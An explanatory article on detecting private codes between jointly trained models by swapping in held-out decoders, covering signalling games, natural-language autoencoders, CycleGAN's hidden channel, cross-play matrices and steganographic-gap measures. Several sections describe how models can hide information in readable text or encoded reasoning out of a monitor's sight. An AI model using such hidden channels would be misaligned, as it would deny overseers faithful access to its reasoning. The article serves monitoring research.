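# Detecting private codes by swapping in held-out or independently trained decoders

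## What is a private code, and why does joint training produce one?

In machine learning, a private code is a way of using messages that lets one model recover information that a competent outside reader could not recover from them. Such codes can arise when two models train together. An encoder turns a state (an image, an intention, a vector of numbers from inside another network) into a message, and a decoder recovers the state from the message or acts on it. If the encoder's reward depends only on the success of the decoder it trains with, the two can settle on any convention that works for them. People who read the messages later may find gibberish, or normal-looking sentences that mean something different to the decoder.

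The problem comes up in two fields. Researchers in emergent communication train agents to signal to each other from scratch and study the languages that result. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to train models that describe another model's internal states in English. People are meant to read these descriptions to check on the model, which they couldn't do if the descriptions relied on a private code.

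### A game with four rooms

The philosopher David Lewis set out the simplest model of this situation in *Convention* (1969). In his signalling game, as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* describes it, nature picks one of N states at random, a sender sees the state and chooses one of N signals, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of N acts. Each state has exactly one right act, and both players get a payoff of one if the receiver chooses it and zero otherwise.

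Suppose a key is in the kitchen, the garage, the attic or the cellar. The encoder receives the key's location and sends the word "kitchen", "garage", "attic" or "cellar" to the decoder, which then chooses a room. The encoder can assign any of the four words to the first room, any of the remaining three to the second, and so on, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 one-to-one codes. All 24 lead a decoder that has learned the same code to the key every time, but only one uses the words with their English meanings.

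Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, write the game with two matrices. The encoder's matrix P has a 1 in row i, column j if the encoder sends symbol j in state i; the decoder's matrix Q has a 1 in row j, column i if the decoder answers symbol j with state i. With n equally likely states the shared payoff is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(PQ),$$

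and it reaches its maximum when P is a permutation matrix and Q is its transpose. There are n! such pairs. To relabel the symbols, multiply P on the right by any permutation matrix Π and Q on the left by Π's transpose. The two cancel, PQ stays as it was, and so does the payoff. Weighting the states, so that finding the key in the cellar counts for more than finding it in the kitchen, makes no difference to this, because the weights multiply the same product PQ.

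An English speaker who listens in on a pair with a randomly chosen code finds the key one time in four on average, the same rate as blind guessing. The English speaker never finds it under nine of the 24 codes.

Not every pair reaches a perfect code. Hofbauer and Huttegger describe a standard model of evolution in which more successful strategies spread, and in games with three or more signals, some starting points lead to partial communication. With four rooms, the encoder might use one word for three of them and another for the fourth, and the pair would then find the key half the time. Outsiders would do badly with those messages too, but no information about the three rooms is hidden from them, because the messages don't distinguish those rooms for any reader, including the co-trained decoder.

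### What the training objective rewards

Real encoders send longer messages about richer states, and the usual way to score them is mutual information, written I(S;Z): how much the message Z reduces uncertainty about the state S. Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each state given each message, p(s|z), which is rarely available for a neural network. So researchers put a trained decoder q(s|z) in its place and maximise a lower bound:

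$$I(S;Z) \;\geq\; H(S) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(s \mid z)].$$

H(S) is the entropy of the state, the uncertainty before any message arrives. For four equally likely rooms, it is two bits. The second term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the correct state. As *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains, the inequality holds because the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, cannot be negative, and the two sides are equal when q matches the true p(s|z). Neither model can change H(S), so training affects only the second term. With a perfect code, the decoder gives the correct room probability one, so the logarithm is zero and the bound is the full two bits.

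The encoder can send z′ = π(z) instead of z, where π is any one-to-one map, without changing the reward, as long as the decoder is adjusted to q′(s|z′) = q(s|π⁻¹(z′)). For every state and message, the new decoder gives the correct state the same probability as the old one did, so the average is the same and the objective doesn't favor either code. The map could swap "attic" and "cellar" or, if the two networks can learn it, turn each paragraph of English into a string of punctuation marks.

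The fact that different codes can score equally well does not show that a pair already using English will abandon it. Training changes networks in small steps, so a pair that begins with a readable code may well stay close to it, while a pair that begins with random symbols has no particular reason to develop a readable one.

The argument also depends on the decoder changing along with the messages. If another reader's guesses replace q in the formula, the bound falls short of the true mutual information by the average KL divergence between p(s|z) and those guesses. A message can therefore carry two bits about the key without helping the person reading it to guess the key.

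### Natural-language autoencoders

Interpretability researchers now apply an objective of this kind to English text. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of models to translate activations into text and back. The method starts with three copies of one language model, according to Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

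In detail, the researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt at the place where the vector for one ordinary token (a word or piece of a word) would stand, and the verbalizer writes an explanation of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor is the same model cut off at the layer the activation came from, with a learned affine map on top that turns its state at the last token into a vector. The score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

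$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the mean over many activations. A reconstructor that always answered with the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At each training step the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from descriptions to activations, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it samples several descriptions and shifts towards those that gave the reconstructor a smaller error.

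Minimising squared error is a special case of maximising the bound above. If q is a Gaussian distribution centred on the rebuilt vector, with a fixed spread, then log q is minus the squared error, up to a scale and a constant. The relabelling argument therefore also applies to squared error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

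Something other than the reconstruction score has to keep the text in English. The method uses two such ties to human language, or anchors. The first is a supervised start. Before joint training, the researchers have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and write short summaries of what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each snippet. They then teach the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The second anchor is a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, which normally discourages a model from drifting away from its starting version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently arriving at a closely related method, which also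 used a supervised start and a KL penalty.

The start seems to matter a great deal. The summaries have a recognisable style of short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and this style survives all the later training although the score does not reward it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that without the start, some early runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up, which is why they introduced it. This was an observation from development runs rather than a controlled experiment, but it fits the relabelling argument. An unprepared copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense at first. The reconstructor then has no readable code to learn from, but it can still learn from any regularities in the nonsense.

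Another informal observation from the same work shows that quite different text can reach the same FVE. The verbalizer's reward used the logarithm of the error. Removing the logarithm slowed convergence, but the explanations were substantially better written and more coherent at the same FVE.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026, draft) connects this set-up to Lewis by treating the training as a referential game, the modern descendant of the signalling game. The verbalizer speaks and the reconstructor listens. The verbalizer learns to be understood by the reconstructor, but after training a human overseer reads its output. By then the pair might have drifted into conventions that the overseer would neither understand nor notice. Both papers report tests of whether trained pairs have drifted in this way.

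### When a private code pays

In the examples so far, the private code has done only as well as the public one. In some tasks it does better, and the classic case is CycleGAN, a 2017 image model that learns to translate between two kinds of picture without matched examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One network turned photographs into maps and another turned maps into photographs. Two discriminator networks judged whether the outputs looked like real maps and real photographs, and a "cyclic consistency" loss penalised any difference between a photograph and the version rebuilt from its map.

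The reconstructed photographs contained details that the generated maps did not appear to show. For example, one white roof had a pattern of black dots. The same area looked plain grey on the map, yet the reconstruction had all the dots in the right places. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's local contrast, they found faint variation throughout the regions that had looked empty.

They then added noise to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Noise with an amplitude of about three brightness levels out of 256 did nearly as much damage as any stronger noise, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which disturbs the visible shapes of a map more than its fine grain, did much less damage. So most of the information about the photograph was in a faint, fine-grained signal rather than in the streets and buildings that a person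 would read off the map.

The hidden channel arose because a map holds less information than a photograph. One map fits a vast number of photographs, with different roof colours and different trees, so the second network could not work out which photograph to rebuild from ordinary map features alone. The loss still required it to rebuild the original, so a pair of networks with a hidden channel scored strictly better than a pair without one. Both networks adapted to the channel. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make the second network produce a photograph the researchers had chosen, which means that the decoder was becoming more sensitive to faint marks.

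An English description of an activation is probably in a similar position. The activation contains more than a few hundred tokens of plain English can convey (at an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, 20 to 40% of the variance is still missing), so any extra way to pass information through the text would earn reward. CycleGAN also had a kind of anchor, because its discriminators checked that the maps looked realistic, which they did.

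### Three forms of private code

The garbled runs and the grey roof are different failures, and there is one more that resembles neither of them.

The encoder may write strings that no person can understand, yet the decoder can still rebuild the state from them. This is the easiest form of private code to notice, because anyone who reads the strings can tell that something has gone wrong.

A message can be fluent English even when the code has changed what its words mean. This is true of 23 of the 24 codes in the key game. For example, the encoder may say "attic" when the key is in the cellar, and the English speaker goes to the wrong room without any warning. A false statement is part of a code only if the decoder reliably recovers something true from it, as when it takes "attic" to mean the cellar. Natural-language autoencoders sometimes invent details about the text that the target model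 was reading, and an invented detail is simply an error if the reconstructor gets nothing true from it.

Finally, a message may be readable and correct but carry extra information that a reader would not notice. Suppose the key is in the attic and the encoder writes "Attic", with a capital A that the decoder uses to identify the shelf. A reader would learn where the key is without knowing that the message also specifies the shelf. CycleGAN's maps are an example of this kind of code. Text can carry extra information too. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five snippets, and five snippets can be ordered in 120 ways, so the order alone could carry nearly seven bits without changing a word.

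The word "steganography" (hidden writing) makes two kinds of code harder to distinguish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it in one place for token strings that no person can interpret and in another for information beyond the overt meaning of a text. A penalty for departing from ordinary English discourages the unreadable strings fairly directly, but it does much less to prevent information from being hidden in readable text, such as in the choice of a capital letter.

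None of the three requires intent. CycleGAN had no representation of an observer to hide things from; its signal resulted from a loss function and a difference in capacity. Lewis made a similar point about people. Philosophers had objected that language could not rest on agreement, since people would have needed a language to negotiate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) presents his theory as a response that explains convention without requiring explicit or tacit agreement.

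A code is private only relative to a set of readers, so a claim of privacy is incomplete unless it names them. A person looking at the CycleGAN map sees a grey roof. With the contrast turned up, the same person can see that something is there but can't tell what it encodes, while the second network can recover the dots. For a natural-language autoencoder, the readers who matter are the people who will rely on the explanations. Most experiments use another model in their place, and a model with the same origins as the pair may be able to decode information that those people cannot.

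## How does swapping the decoder measure a private code?

A swap test gives the same messages to two decoders and compares how much each recovers. The co-trained decoder's success supplied the encoder's reward, while the held-out decoder had no influence on the encoder's training and never trained on its messages. If the co-trained decoder recovers much more than a competent held-out decoder does, that is evidence of a private code.

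### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder, run it on a set of test states, and record each message together with the state behind it.
2. Give the messages to the co-trained decoder and record its answers.
3. Give the same messages, with the same instructions and background information, to the held-out decoder.
4. Score both sets of answers against the true states by the same rule.
5. Subtract the held-out decoder's score from the co-trained decoder's score. The result is the swap gap.

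The scoring rule depends on the task. In the key game it is the share of keys found, and for a natural-language autoencoder it is usually the fraction of variance explained (FVE).

Encoders often sample their messages at random, so the same state can produce a clear message one time and a vague one the next. If the two decoders read different batches, part of the gap could be due to chance. Giving both decoders the same batch removes this source of error.

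In their preprint *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues apply the same comparison to the written reasoning of language models and set out when it can work. The auditor must be able to intercept a message, replay it to another reader, and observe both readers' responses without causing real-world harm. The message must also affect behaviour during the test. If a decoder picked up a hidden instruction but acted on it a month later, the test would find no gap.

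### Every encoder with every decoder

A single swap gives one number, which depends both on how private the code is and on how good the outsider is at the task. Researchers who train several pairs independently can partly separate the two by testing every encoder with every decoder. Write S_ij for the score when decoder j reads the messages of encoder i. In the resulting matrix, the self-play scores lie on the diagonal and the cross-play scores lie off it. With n pairs, the two averages are

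$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} S_{ii}, \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij},$$

and the average gap is SP − XP.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built matrices of this kind for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints. They trained twelve agents with each method, had every agent play 10,000 games with every other, and averaged the off-diagonal entries to get the cross-play score. The heatmaps in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) have the same layout, with a row for each training run of an agent and a column for each run of its partner.

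Two runs can usually be paired in two ways, since either can supply the encoder. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, average over both:

$$\text{XP}(1,2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{12} + S_{21}).$$

The full matrix has an advantage over a single swap. Suppose three pairs all use ordinary English, but decoder 3 is a poor reader:

| | Decoder 1 | Decoder 2 | Decoder 3 |
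|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Encoder 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Encoder 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If a researcher tests encoder 1 by swapping in decoder 3, the gap is 0.30, even though the messages are not private. The gap over the whole matrix is zero, because the diagonal and off-diagonal cells both average 0.80. The overall gap is zero whenever each score is the sum of the encoder's contribution and the decoder's, S_ij = a_i + b_j. Each run has equal weight in both averages, so differences in skill cancel and only effects of the particular pairing remain, such as a shared code.

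The cancellation is only approximate if skills combine in some other way. It also doesn't help with an outside reader that has no encoder of its own, because that reader has no cell on the diagonal. Researchers have to check its competence separately.

### Two unrelated codes for eight rooms

In an eight-room version of the key game, two pairs each settle on a one-to-one code at random. Each decoder decodes its own partner's messages correctly, so the self-play score is 1.00. The expected cross-play score is 1/8.

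Suppose encoder 1 sends the word π₁(s) when the key is in room s. Decoder 2 then goes to the room for which its own partner would have sent that word, π₂⁻¹(π₁(s)). Together, the two steps shuffle the eight rooms, and since the codes are unrelated, every shuffle is equally likely. Decoder 2 finds the key only if the shuffle leaves room s in place (a fixed point). Each room stays in place with probability 1/8, so a random shuffle has 8 × 1/8 = 1 fixed point on average, which gives an average score of 1/8.

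Individual pairs vary a lot around this average. About 37% of random shuffles have no fixed point, 37% have one, 18% have two and the remaining 8% have three or more. A researcher who tested only one pair could easily see a score of 0 or 0.25 from unrelated codes.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar game with ten identical levers. Two players get a point if they choose the same lever. Agents that trained together always succeed, while agents that trained separately match one time in ten on average.

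Cross-play can also score worse than random guessing. Muglich and colleagues give the example of two chess players who greet each other with either a handshake or a fist bump, and score +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A pair that always shakes hands scores +1, and so does a pair that always bumps fists. When a player from one pair meets a player from the other, they score −1, whereas choosing at random would average 0.

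### A small gap between anchored pairs

Pairs anchored to English should do much better with partners they didn't train with. Suppose that in the eight-room game such pairs score 0.90 in self-play and 0.78 in cross-play, a gap of 0.12.

Random guessing would score 0.125. The co-trained decoder scores 0.775 above chance and the outside decoder 0.655 above chance, so the gap between them is 0.12, or about 15% of the co-trained decoder's above-chance score. In a game with only two rooms, random guessing would score 0.50, and the same two decoder scores would put the gap at 30%.

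A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the chance level, and for many tasks there is no obvious guessing rate. In a preprint on natural-language autoencoders, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, estimates one by comparing rebuilt activations with the wrong originals. If "floor" is the average cosine similarity of these mismatched pairs, the corrected score is

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

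which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto calls the difference between the corrected scores of the co-trained and independent reconstructors the evaluator gap.

Gaps of the same size can have different causes. If an outside decoder matches the co-trained decoder's 0.90 on seven rooms but always gets the eighth wrong, it will score 0.79. One private word would therefore produce a gap of about 0.11, but so would a slightly less skilful decoder that does a little worse on every room. A researcher with access to individual answers can distinguish these cases by breaking the scores down by room, without collecting more data.

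### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an ideal reader, so in the eight-room game every one-to-one code carries three bits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the cipher, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

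Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reader with a class of readers, V, and measure how much the best reader in that class can get out of a message:

$$I_V(Z \to S) = H_V(S) - H_V(S \mid Z), \qquad H_V(S \mid Z) = \inf_{q \in V} \mathbb{E}[-\log q(s \mid z)].$$

H_V(S) is the same quantity for readers in V who do not see the message. If V includes every possible reader, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

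Suppose V contains two readers of the eight-room messages. One takes every word literally, and the other ignores the message and gives each room a probability of 1/8. Under a private code, the literal reader will sometimes give the true room a probability of zero, which makes its logarithmic penalty infinite. The best reader in V is then the one that ignores the message, so the usable information is zero. If V also contained a reader for every possible codebook, the usable information would be three bits, even though the messages would be the same.

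The result depends on how the message is processed as well as on the message itself. No computation can add mutual information, but Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a text lets people use contents they could not use before. In the key game, a dictionary from the private code into English would do the same.

They also require V to include the option of ignoring the message, which is why usable information can't be negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version of the measure, which can be negative for a single message if a reader would have predicted better without it. This happens when an English speaker reads "attic" but the key is in the cellar, so pointwise scores could help a researcher find the messages that mislead outsiders.

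Fraction of variance explained (FVE) fits into the same framework. Xu and colleagues show that for linear readers with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information equals FVE multiplied by the total variance. The same algebra works for a neural reconstructor. So when two reconstructors read the same descriptions, the difference in their FVE is proportional to the difference in how much usable information they extract.

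### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues turn usable information into a measure of hidden content. They first replace log-probabilities, which are hard to compare across language models, with any score that suits the task, such as accuracy. For each reader, they then take the best average score with the message and subtract the best average score without it. They call the reader who may know the code the Receiver, and a trusted outsider of similar ability the Sentinel. The raw and normalised steganographic gaps are

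$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}.$$

In the anchored example, the co-trained Receiver gains 0.775 from the message and the outside Sentinel gains 0.655. The raw gap is 0.12 and the normalised gap is about 0.15, which is the 15% calculated above. When both gains are positive and the Receiver's is larger, the normalised gap is the fraction of the usable information that the Sentinel misses.

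Here the raw steganographic gap equals the swap gap, because both readers would guess equally well without a message. In other cases the two gaps differ. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a language model to summarise loan applications and to predict the decision from its own summary. Given the summary, the trained model and the original base model both reached 88% accuracy, so the swap gap was zero. But the base model did worse without the summary, so the summary improved its accuracy by about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the trained model. The normalised steganographic gap was therefore −1.00.

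This value is negative because the outsider started from a lower baseline and had more room to improve, not because it had access to a secret. The summaries conveyed the decision through a positive or negative tone, which any capable model could detect, so both measures correctly showed no sign of a private code.

In another experiment, models followed a series of coin flips and learned to write their reasoning with "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, or with a larger codebook that also allowed "East" for heads and "West" for tails. When a model that had learned no code words read reasoning that used the larger codebook, the normalised gap was 0.92. It was only 0.29 when the reader had learned "Sun" and "Moon". The experiment shows that the measure responds to private codes, but it doesn't show how often language models develop them, because the researchers planted these codes.

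The gap also depends on the question the readers have to answer. Anwar and colleagues encoded reasoning with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet and leaves digits unchanged. When the task was to find the answer to the original problem, the gap stayed near zero because the outsider could still read the numbers. When the task was to detect remarks about being under evaluation, which the researchers had inserted into some texts, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more words. In the key game, a test that covers only the room will never detect that a capital A in "Attic" stands for a shelf.

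The definition calls for the best performance each reader can achieve, but researchers usually just prompt a model and see how well it does. If a poor prompt lowers the outsider's performance, the measured gap will be too large, and if it lowers the co-trained decoder's, the gap will be too small.

### Information loss and co-adaptation loss

Even without an outsider, one can ask whether a pair fails because the messages are ambiguous or because the decoder misreads them. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separate these possibilities by splitting the training loss in two:

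$$-\mathbb{E}[\log q(s \mid z)] = H(S \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid z)\,\Vert\, q(s \mid z)\big)\big].$$

The first term on the right, the information loss, is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal reader of the encoder's messages. It is zero if every message identifies exactly one state. The other term, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the co-trained decoder is from that ideal reader.

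Rita and colleagues estimate the information loss and the co-adaptation loss with a new decoder. They freeze the original encoder and decoder, then train the new decoder on the encoder's messages until it stops improving. Its remaining loss is an estimate of the information loss. Subtracting this from the original decoder's loss gives the co-adaptation loss.

In their main experiment, small recurrent networks described objects that had six attributes with ten possible values each. The pairs trained on only 4,000 of the million possible objects. The information loss fell to about zero for both familiar and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for familiar objects but rose for new ones. The encoder's messages about new objects were therefore unambiguous, but the decoder it had trained with was misinterpreting them.

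Co-adaptation loss does not measure private codes, despite its name. Two networks with a perfect private code for eight rooms have zero information loss, because each word identifies one room, and zero co-adaptation loss, because the decoder correctly identifies the room from the word. A researcher who saw only these two numbers would see no sign of the private code.

Putting an outside reader into the same equation does reveal the code. Both readers receive the same messages, so the information loss is the same for both and cancels when one subtracts their losses. Measured in log-probability, the swap gap is

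$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_{\text{out}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_{\text{co}})\big],$$

where q_out is the outsider and q_co is the co-trained decoder. The gap is the difference between how badly the two of them misread the messages, and vague messages alone cannot create it.

The formula also implies that an overfitted co-trained decoder makes the gap look smaller. On new objects like those in the experiment by Rita and colleagues, the original partner misreads many messages itself, so an outsider could do almost as well even if the code is completely private. To measure how much information the messages contain, a researcher needs a decoder that has learned the code properly.

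### Frozen and freshly trained readers

A frozen outside decoder, which gets no training with the encoder, tests whether the code is public. A new decoder trained on the encoder's messages is also independent of the original pair, but it only tests whether the code is learnable, and almost any consistent code is learnable with enough examples.

In the eight-room game, a frozen English speaker scores 1/8 on average. A fresh reader trained on messages paired with the correct rooms needs about 22 random examples, on average, to see all eight words, after which it scores 1.00. If a researcher uses this trained reader as the outsider, the swap gap disappears and the private code appears public.

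It is still useful to run both, because the fresh reader helps to explain why a frozen one fails:

| Co-trained decoder | Competent frozen outsider | Fresh reader trained on the messages | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The code is public. |
| High | Low | High | The code is private but learnable. |
| High | Low | Low | The code is hard to learn, or the fresh reader had too little training or capacity. |
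| Low | Low | High | The messages are informative, but the co-trained decoder misreads them. |
| Low | Low | Low | The messages probably say little about the state. |

Whether a decoder counts as held-out depends on whose messages it has trained on. Dingeto trains an independent reconstructor, since it must learn to turn text into activations, but excludes the audited pair's outputs from its training data. The reconstructor can therefore serve as a held-out decoder even though it is newly trained.

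Freezing a reader's weights does not always stop it from learning either. When Anwar and colleagues gave frozen language models more room to reason about coin-flip messages before answering, the models worked out more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, and the steganographic gap shrank. A swap test with a language model as the outsider should therefore fix in advance how much the model may reason, and whether it sees one message at a time or a batch from which it could infer the code.

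### Five runs and twenty cells

If a researcher trains five pairs, the matrix has 25 cells, with five for self-play and twenty for cross-play. The twenty cross-play scores come from only five training runs, so they are not independent. Each run appears in eight of the twenty cells, four times as the encoder and four times as the decoder, so one unusual run affects 40% of the cross-play data. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √20 to get an error bar would wrongly treat them as twenty independent measurements.

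Suppose four of the runs have cross-play scores of 0.80 with one another, while the fifth has its own code and scores 0 with all of them. Twelve cells contain 0.80 and eight contain 0, so the average is 0.48. Treating the cells as independent gives a standard error of 0.09.

A better method is to leave out one run at a time, together with its whole row and column, and to see how much the average changes. Without the odd run it is 0.80, and without any one of the others it is 0.40. The usual formula for this procedure, known as the jackknife, is

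$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i - \bar x)^2},$$

where x_i is the average without run i and x̄ is the mean of these averages. It gives a standard error of 0.32, more than three times the naive figure. With five runs even this is a rough estimate, but it does reflect the fact that the result depends heavily on a single run.

Hu and colleagues' results show how much one agent can change the average. For one of their training methods, the average cross-play score in Hanabi was 17.65 out of 25, and it rose to 21.09 when they removed the worst of the twelve agents. Removing that agent reduced the number of off-diagonal cells from 132 to 110, so the 22 cells involving it must have averaged less than half a point. Playing more games would not have made the average more reliable, because each cell's score was already precise after 10,000 games and the average still depended on only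 twelve agents.

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) raises the same concern about comparing different implementations of a training method. If every run plays with every other, a few bad runs appear in a disproportionate number of pairings and can make a sound implementation look poor.

The unit to count depends on the claim. To measure the swap gap of one verbalizer, a researcher can use its messages as the sample, and a thousand of them may give a precise estimate. To claim that the training method tends to produce private codes, or tends not to, a researcher needs several training runs, because a thousand messages from a single run count as only one observation.

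## Which decoder should be swapped in?

A low score from a held-out decoder may mean that the pair has a private code or that the decoder decodes poorly. A high score can hide a private code if the decoder has picked up the pair's conventions. A good held-out decoder therefore has to decode ordinary messages well and be independent of the pair.

### Ruling out a poor reader

Suppose that in the eight-room game the co-trained decoder scores 0.90 and an outsider scores 0.60. Before attributing the gap to a private code, a researcher can ask people to write notes about where the key is and give them to both decoders. If both scores stay the same, a difference in reading skill explains the whole gap, but if the outsider instead scores 0.88, reading skill explains very little of it.

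This competence check adds one more row to the cross-play matrix, with the human writers H as an extra encoder alongside the trained encoder E. The corrected gap is

$$D = [S(E,\text{co}) - S(E,\text{out})] - [S(H,\text{co}) - S(H,\text{out})],$$

which is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 in the first case and 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28 in the other. As in the full matrix, additive differences in skill cancel. A co-trained decoder that has only ever seen a private code may fail on human notes, which pushes D up, so it's better to report all four scores than D alone.

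The check is only fair if the human notes match the encoder's messages in length and format, because an outsider that can read the single word "attic" may still struggle with four paragraphs under bold headings. The outsider should also have about the same capacity as the co-trained decoder. A much smaller network may fail on difficult text that contains no private code, and a much larger one may work out the code.

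Background knowledge is easier to overlook. If the key is in the kitchen 60% of the time, the co-trained decoder will have learned this and can score 0.60 on blank messages. An outsider that treats all eight rooms as equally likely would score 0.125, and the gap of 0.475 would have nothing to do with the messages. The researcher can tell the outsider how common each state is, or train it on the same states with public messages.

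Finally, some of the encoder's own messages may contain information known to be public, which a competent outsider should be able to recover. Dingeto uses this control in a preprint, with small models and synthetic texts whose true content is known exactly. The method changes one claim in a description at a time. If the reconstruction gets worse, the claim counts as "grounded", meaning that the reconstructor relied on it. Some false claims were grounded, which suggests a code. In the parts of the text that carried these codes, the grounding rate was 0.53 to 0.89 with the co-trained reconstructor and 0.08 to 0.23 with an independent one, but true claims remained grounded with both.

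Dingeto argues that a generally weak reader would have lost the true claims as well. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the true claims might have been about things that are easier to read. Also, when Dingeto trained the target model to keep certain content easy to decode, no codes appeared, and the co-trained and independent reconstructors differed by only about 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 in the standard runs. So independent reconstructors of this kind can do about as well as co-trained ones when there is no code.

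### What makes a decoder independent?

Researchers can change several things to make an outsider more independent, and each change leaves something in common:

| What differs | What the change can expose | What the decoders may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Conventions that arose by chance | The whole training recipe |
| Implementation | Conventions that depend on settings or code | The algorithm and the task |
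| Training data | Associations peculiar to one dataset | The architecture and the training method |
| Phrasing | Reliance on a fixed sentence pattern or order | The meanings given to individual words |
| Architecture | Signals that only one kind of network picks up | The training data |
| Training method | Conventions that one method tends to produce | The task and its rewards |

Dingeto tested whether phrasing mattered by training another independent reconstructor on descriptions with different sentence frames and a different order of facts, keeping only the words for the facts the same. Across three seeds, the results stayed within about 0.05 of those from the original independent reconstructor, so unfamiliar style was probably not why the independent reconstructors failed to decode the codes.

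Changing the training method has less predictable effects. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) trained ten agents with each of three methods to play Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. SAD agents averaged 14.12 points with one another and 11.32 with agents from the other two methods. IQL agents dropped less, from 13.55 to 12.39. But VDN agents scored higher with agents from the other methods, averaging 9.97 points compared with 7.70 with one another, so a partner from a different method is not always a harder test. The VDN agents seem to have developed conventions so specific to each training run that they played better with almost any other kind of partner.

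Yu and colleagues also measured how similar each new partner was to the one an agent had trained with. They replayed the same game histories to both partners and counted how often they chose the same action:

$$\text{similarity} = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{test}}(\tau) = \pi_{\text{train}}(\tau)\}\big],$$

where τ is a history and π(τ) is the action a partner takes after it. Across 900 pairings, similarity closely tracked the score, with correlations of 0.874 to 0.905 depending on the method. If a held-out decoder happens to behave like the co-trained one, then, it will probably score well even with a private code.

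An outsider may often agree with the co-trained decoder because the messages are public and both read them correctly, so agreement alone is not a reason to reject it. Shared mistakes are more informative. In the eight-room game, two unrelated decoders that both get a message wrong should pick the same wrong room about one time in seven, if their errors are spread evenly. Much more agreement than that suggests a common convention, although an ambiguous message can also lead unrelated decoders to the same mistake.

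### Different implementations of one method

Most cross-play tests vary only the random seed between runs, because having several teams write their own training programs would be expensive. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, from August 2026, examined whether this shortcut is safe for Other-Play, a training method that discourages agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. The agents played Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi.

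The researchers started with three network architectures and two strengths of a bonus that encourages agents to vary their actions. They then changed eight other details, including the learning-rate schedule, the starting weights, the number of hidden layers and how heavily the agents discounted future rewards. This gave them 22 implementations, and they trained each with eight seeds to produce 176 policies.

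The researchers discarded the eleven implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play, so that incompetent agents would not be mistaken for incompatible ones. The remaining agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with partners from other implementations (4.75 to 4.94), a difference of 0.04 points. A rough calculation from the two intervals is consistent with a true loss of up to about 0.3 points, or 6 to 7% of the score, but not with a collapse.

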